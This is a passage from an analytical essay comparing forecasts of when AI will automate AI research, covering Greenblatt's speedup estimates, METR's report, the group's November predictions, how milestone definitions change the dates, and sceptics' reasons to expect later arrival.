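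Greenblatt explained in a footnote that almost all of the change in his forecast would come from concluding that AI was already further along than he had thought, rather than from researchers working faster. He believed the speedup was about 1.55. If it was really 4, the models had to be much closer to an Automated Coder than he had supposed, whatever the pace of progress from then on.

The three-parameter formula gives a rough estimate of this effect, if a labour speedup can stand in for coding uplift. Going from 1.55 to 20 takes 5.1 doublings of the excess, or one every 9.4 months over Greenblatt's four years. Starting from 4 leaves only 2.7 doublings, which take 2.1 years at the same rate, so the higher starting point alone removes nearly half the wait. Shortening the wait further, to 1.3 years, requires a doubling time of about six months. That also makes sense, since AI that has already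 reached 4 must have been improving faster than he thought.

This reasoning works only if the speedup is evidence of what the AI can do. A company could get a fourfold gain from a model that was excellent at routine code but no closer to replacing anyone, much as farm machinery multiplied output without being able to farm alone. Greenblatt's inference assumes that in AI R&D, the skills that save researchers most of their time are largely the ones that would let AI continue without them. That seems reasonable for coding, because an agent that saves an engineer 95% of the work must be able to plan, test and correct itself. It is less convincing for choosing research directions, which may explain why he would still have put parity more than a year after the Automated Coder.

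### The November forecasts

Seven months later, METR's report on Anthropic gave a speedup nearly as large as the one Greenblatt had discussed. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's ratio of 1.9 gives about the same figure if AI is credited with 80% of the increase. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress 1.7 times as fast requires a labour speedup of 3.7. According to the newsletter thezvi, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of 1.7 or more by November.

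On 10 November, all the update's forecasters predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Lifland's earlier median was around 2030. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They also judged that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August reality had still been behind it.

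They arrived at dates for the researcher milestone in several ways:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
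| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four forecasts leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, so they could all be too late. They could also all be too early, because they draw on data from the same few months at the same few companies. Only the forecast from Anthropic's automation levels extrapolates a measure similar to the removal test, while the others extrapolate speed or skill. Even in that forecast, Claude leading a quarter of the work would fall far short of it leading the most important part.

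The February date shows the danger of feeding a surprising number into a model. The group ran its existing simulations and discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations give a good forecast if the model was right about how AI research works. But if progress sped up for a reason the model doesn't include, or if METR's estimate was too high, they are just the most extreme ones. When the group also required a pace of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because simulations that went from almost no speedup to 1.7 within months made up a smaller share of those left. The group didn't adopt February as its own forecast and said it could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

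The estimate of 1.7 is very uncertain. METR's range for the whole acceleration is 1.3 to 3. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives a range of 1.24 to 2.6, which Greenblatt's formula converts to labour speedups of about 1.8 to 9. With a five-month doubling time, the three-parameter formula would then put the Automated Coder about 23 months away for the low speedup and about 6 months away for the high one. A forecaster who had thought 1.7 very unlikely should also suspect that the true value is nearer the low end of the range, because measurement error could explain the surprising estimate.

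### How much the definition matters

Cotra warned in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. By her own dates, if adequacy is two years away, parity is about four years away and supremacy about five, so the wait for the strongest version of the removal test is about 2.5 times the wait for the weakest.

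Greenblatt's April figures show that the choice of milestone makes a larger proportional difference to a forecast when the milestones are closer. He actually expected parity in AI R&D in 5 years and the Automated Coder in 4, so choosing the harder milestone made the forecast 25% longer. If the fourfold speedup had been real, the waits would have been 2.5 and 1.3 years, and the same choice would have nearly doubled the forecast. The gap between the milestones was about a year in both cases, but it was a larger part of the shorter wait.

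Davidson's interval also roughly doubles with a different definition. He gave even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks. When he counted only tasks in AI R&D, he gave a 30% chance of less than three years and a 70% chance of less than ten, which suggests a median of five or six years. This second interval would probably start sooner, because AI would reach 20% of AI R&D tasks before it reached 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

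Other changes make little difference. Replacing a 20-fold speedup with a 32-fold one at the Automated Coder lengthens the wait in Kokotajlo's forecast from 21 months to 25. Greenblatt gave full automation by the end of 2028 nearly the same probability as parity. Cotra's warning therefore applies mostly to definitions that change which people AI must replace, or whether it must outperform them or only keep the work going. Changing a percentage matters less, as long as progress is fast when AI reaches that threshold.

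Some forecasts disagree less than they seem to, for the same reason. Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028, and Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years. These forecasts are close together because an AI that built a successor very slowly would satisfy both. Neither implies that human researchers will be worthless by then.

### Reasons to expect later dates

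Some critics of the 2027 forecasts accept most of the reasoning behind them. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even with no attempt to slow down. He also thinks that many people had failed to update their views earlier, and that METR's report contained little that the companies had not already been saying.

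Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. She had said that some of the existing evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, that is, if the trend is extended without asking what might interrupt it.

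The August update describes several ways progress could be interrupted. Lifland thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress where synthetic data is not enough. Halstead suggested that AIs' judgement and reliability in following people's intentions might improve more slowly than their technical skill and hold back the speedup. Both also allowed for mistakes nobody had thought of. Lifland had experience of this from the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, and by August he thought that later date looked better.

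Naam makes the most specific objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the forecasts with data from real research work at OpenAI and finds that the longest tasks agents there can do reliably are much shorter than METR's benchmark suggests. He adds that the length of tasks they can do with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

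OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If tasks of two to four hours count as three hours and tasks of four to eight hours as six, METR's basic formula gives the agents a 50% time horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The October figure is far below METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but the increase since March amounts to a doubling about every five months, not much slower than the trend on METR's benchmark. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17.

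The 80% figures are weak evidence because they are extrapolated well outside the range of the data. But the pattern would be consistent with agents that have begun to succeed at many long tasks but keep failing at a share of short ones. A forecast based on speedups would largely miss those failures, which matter most when no person is left to take over the work.
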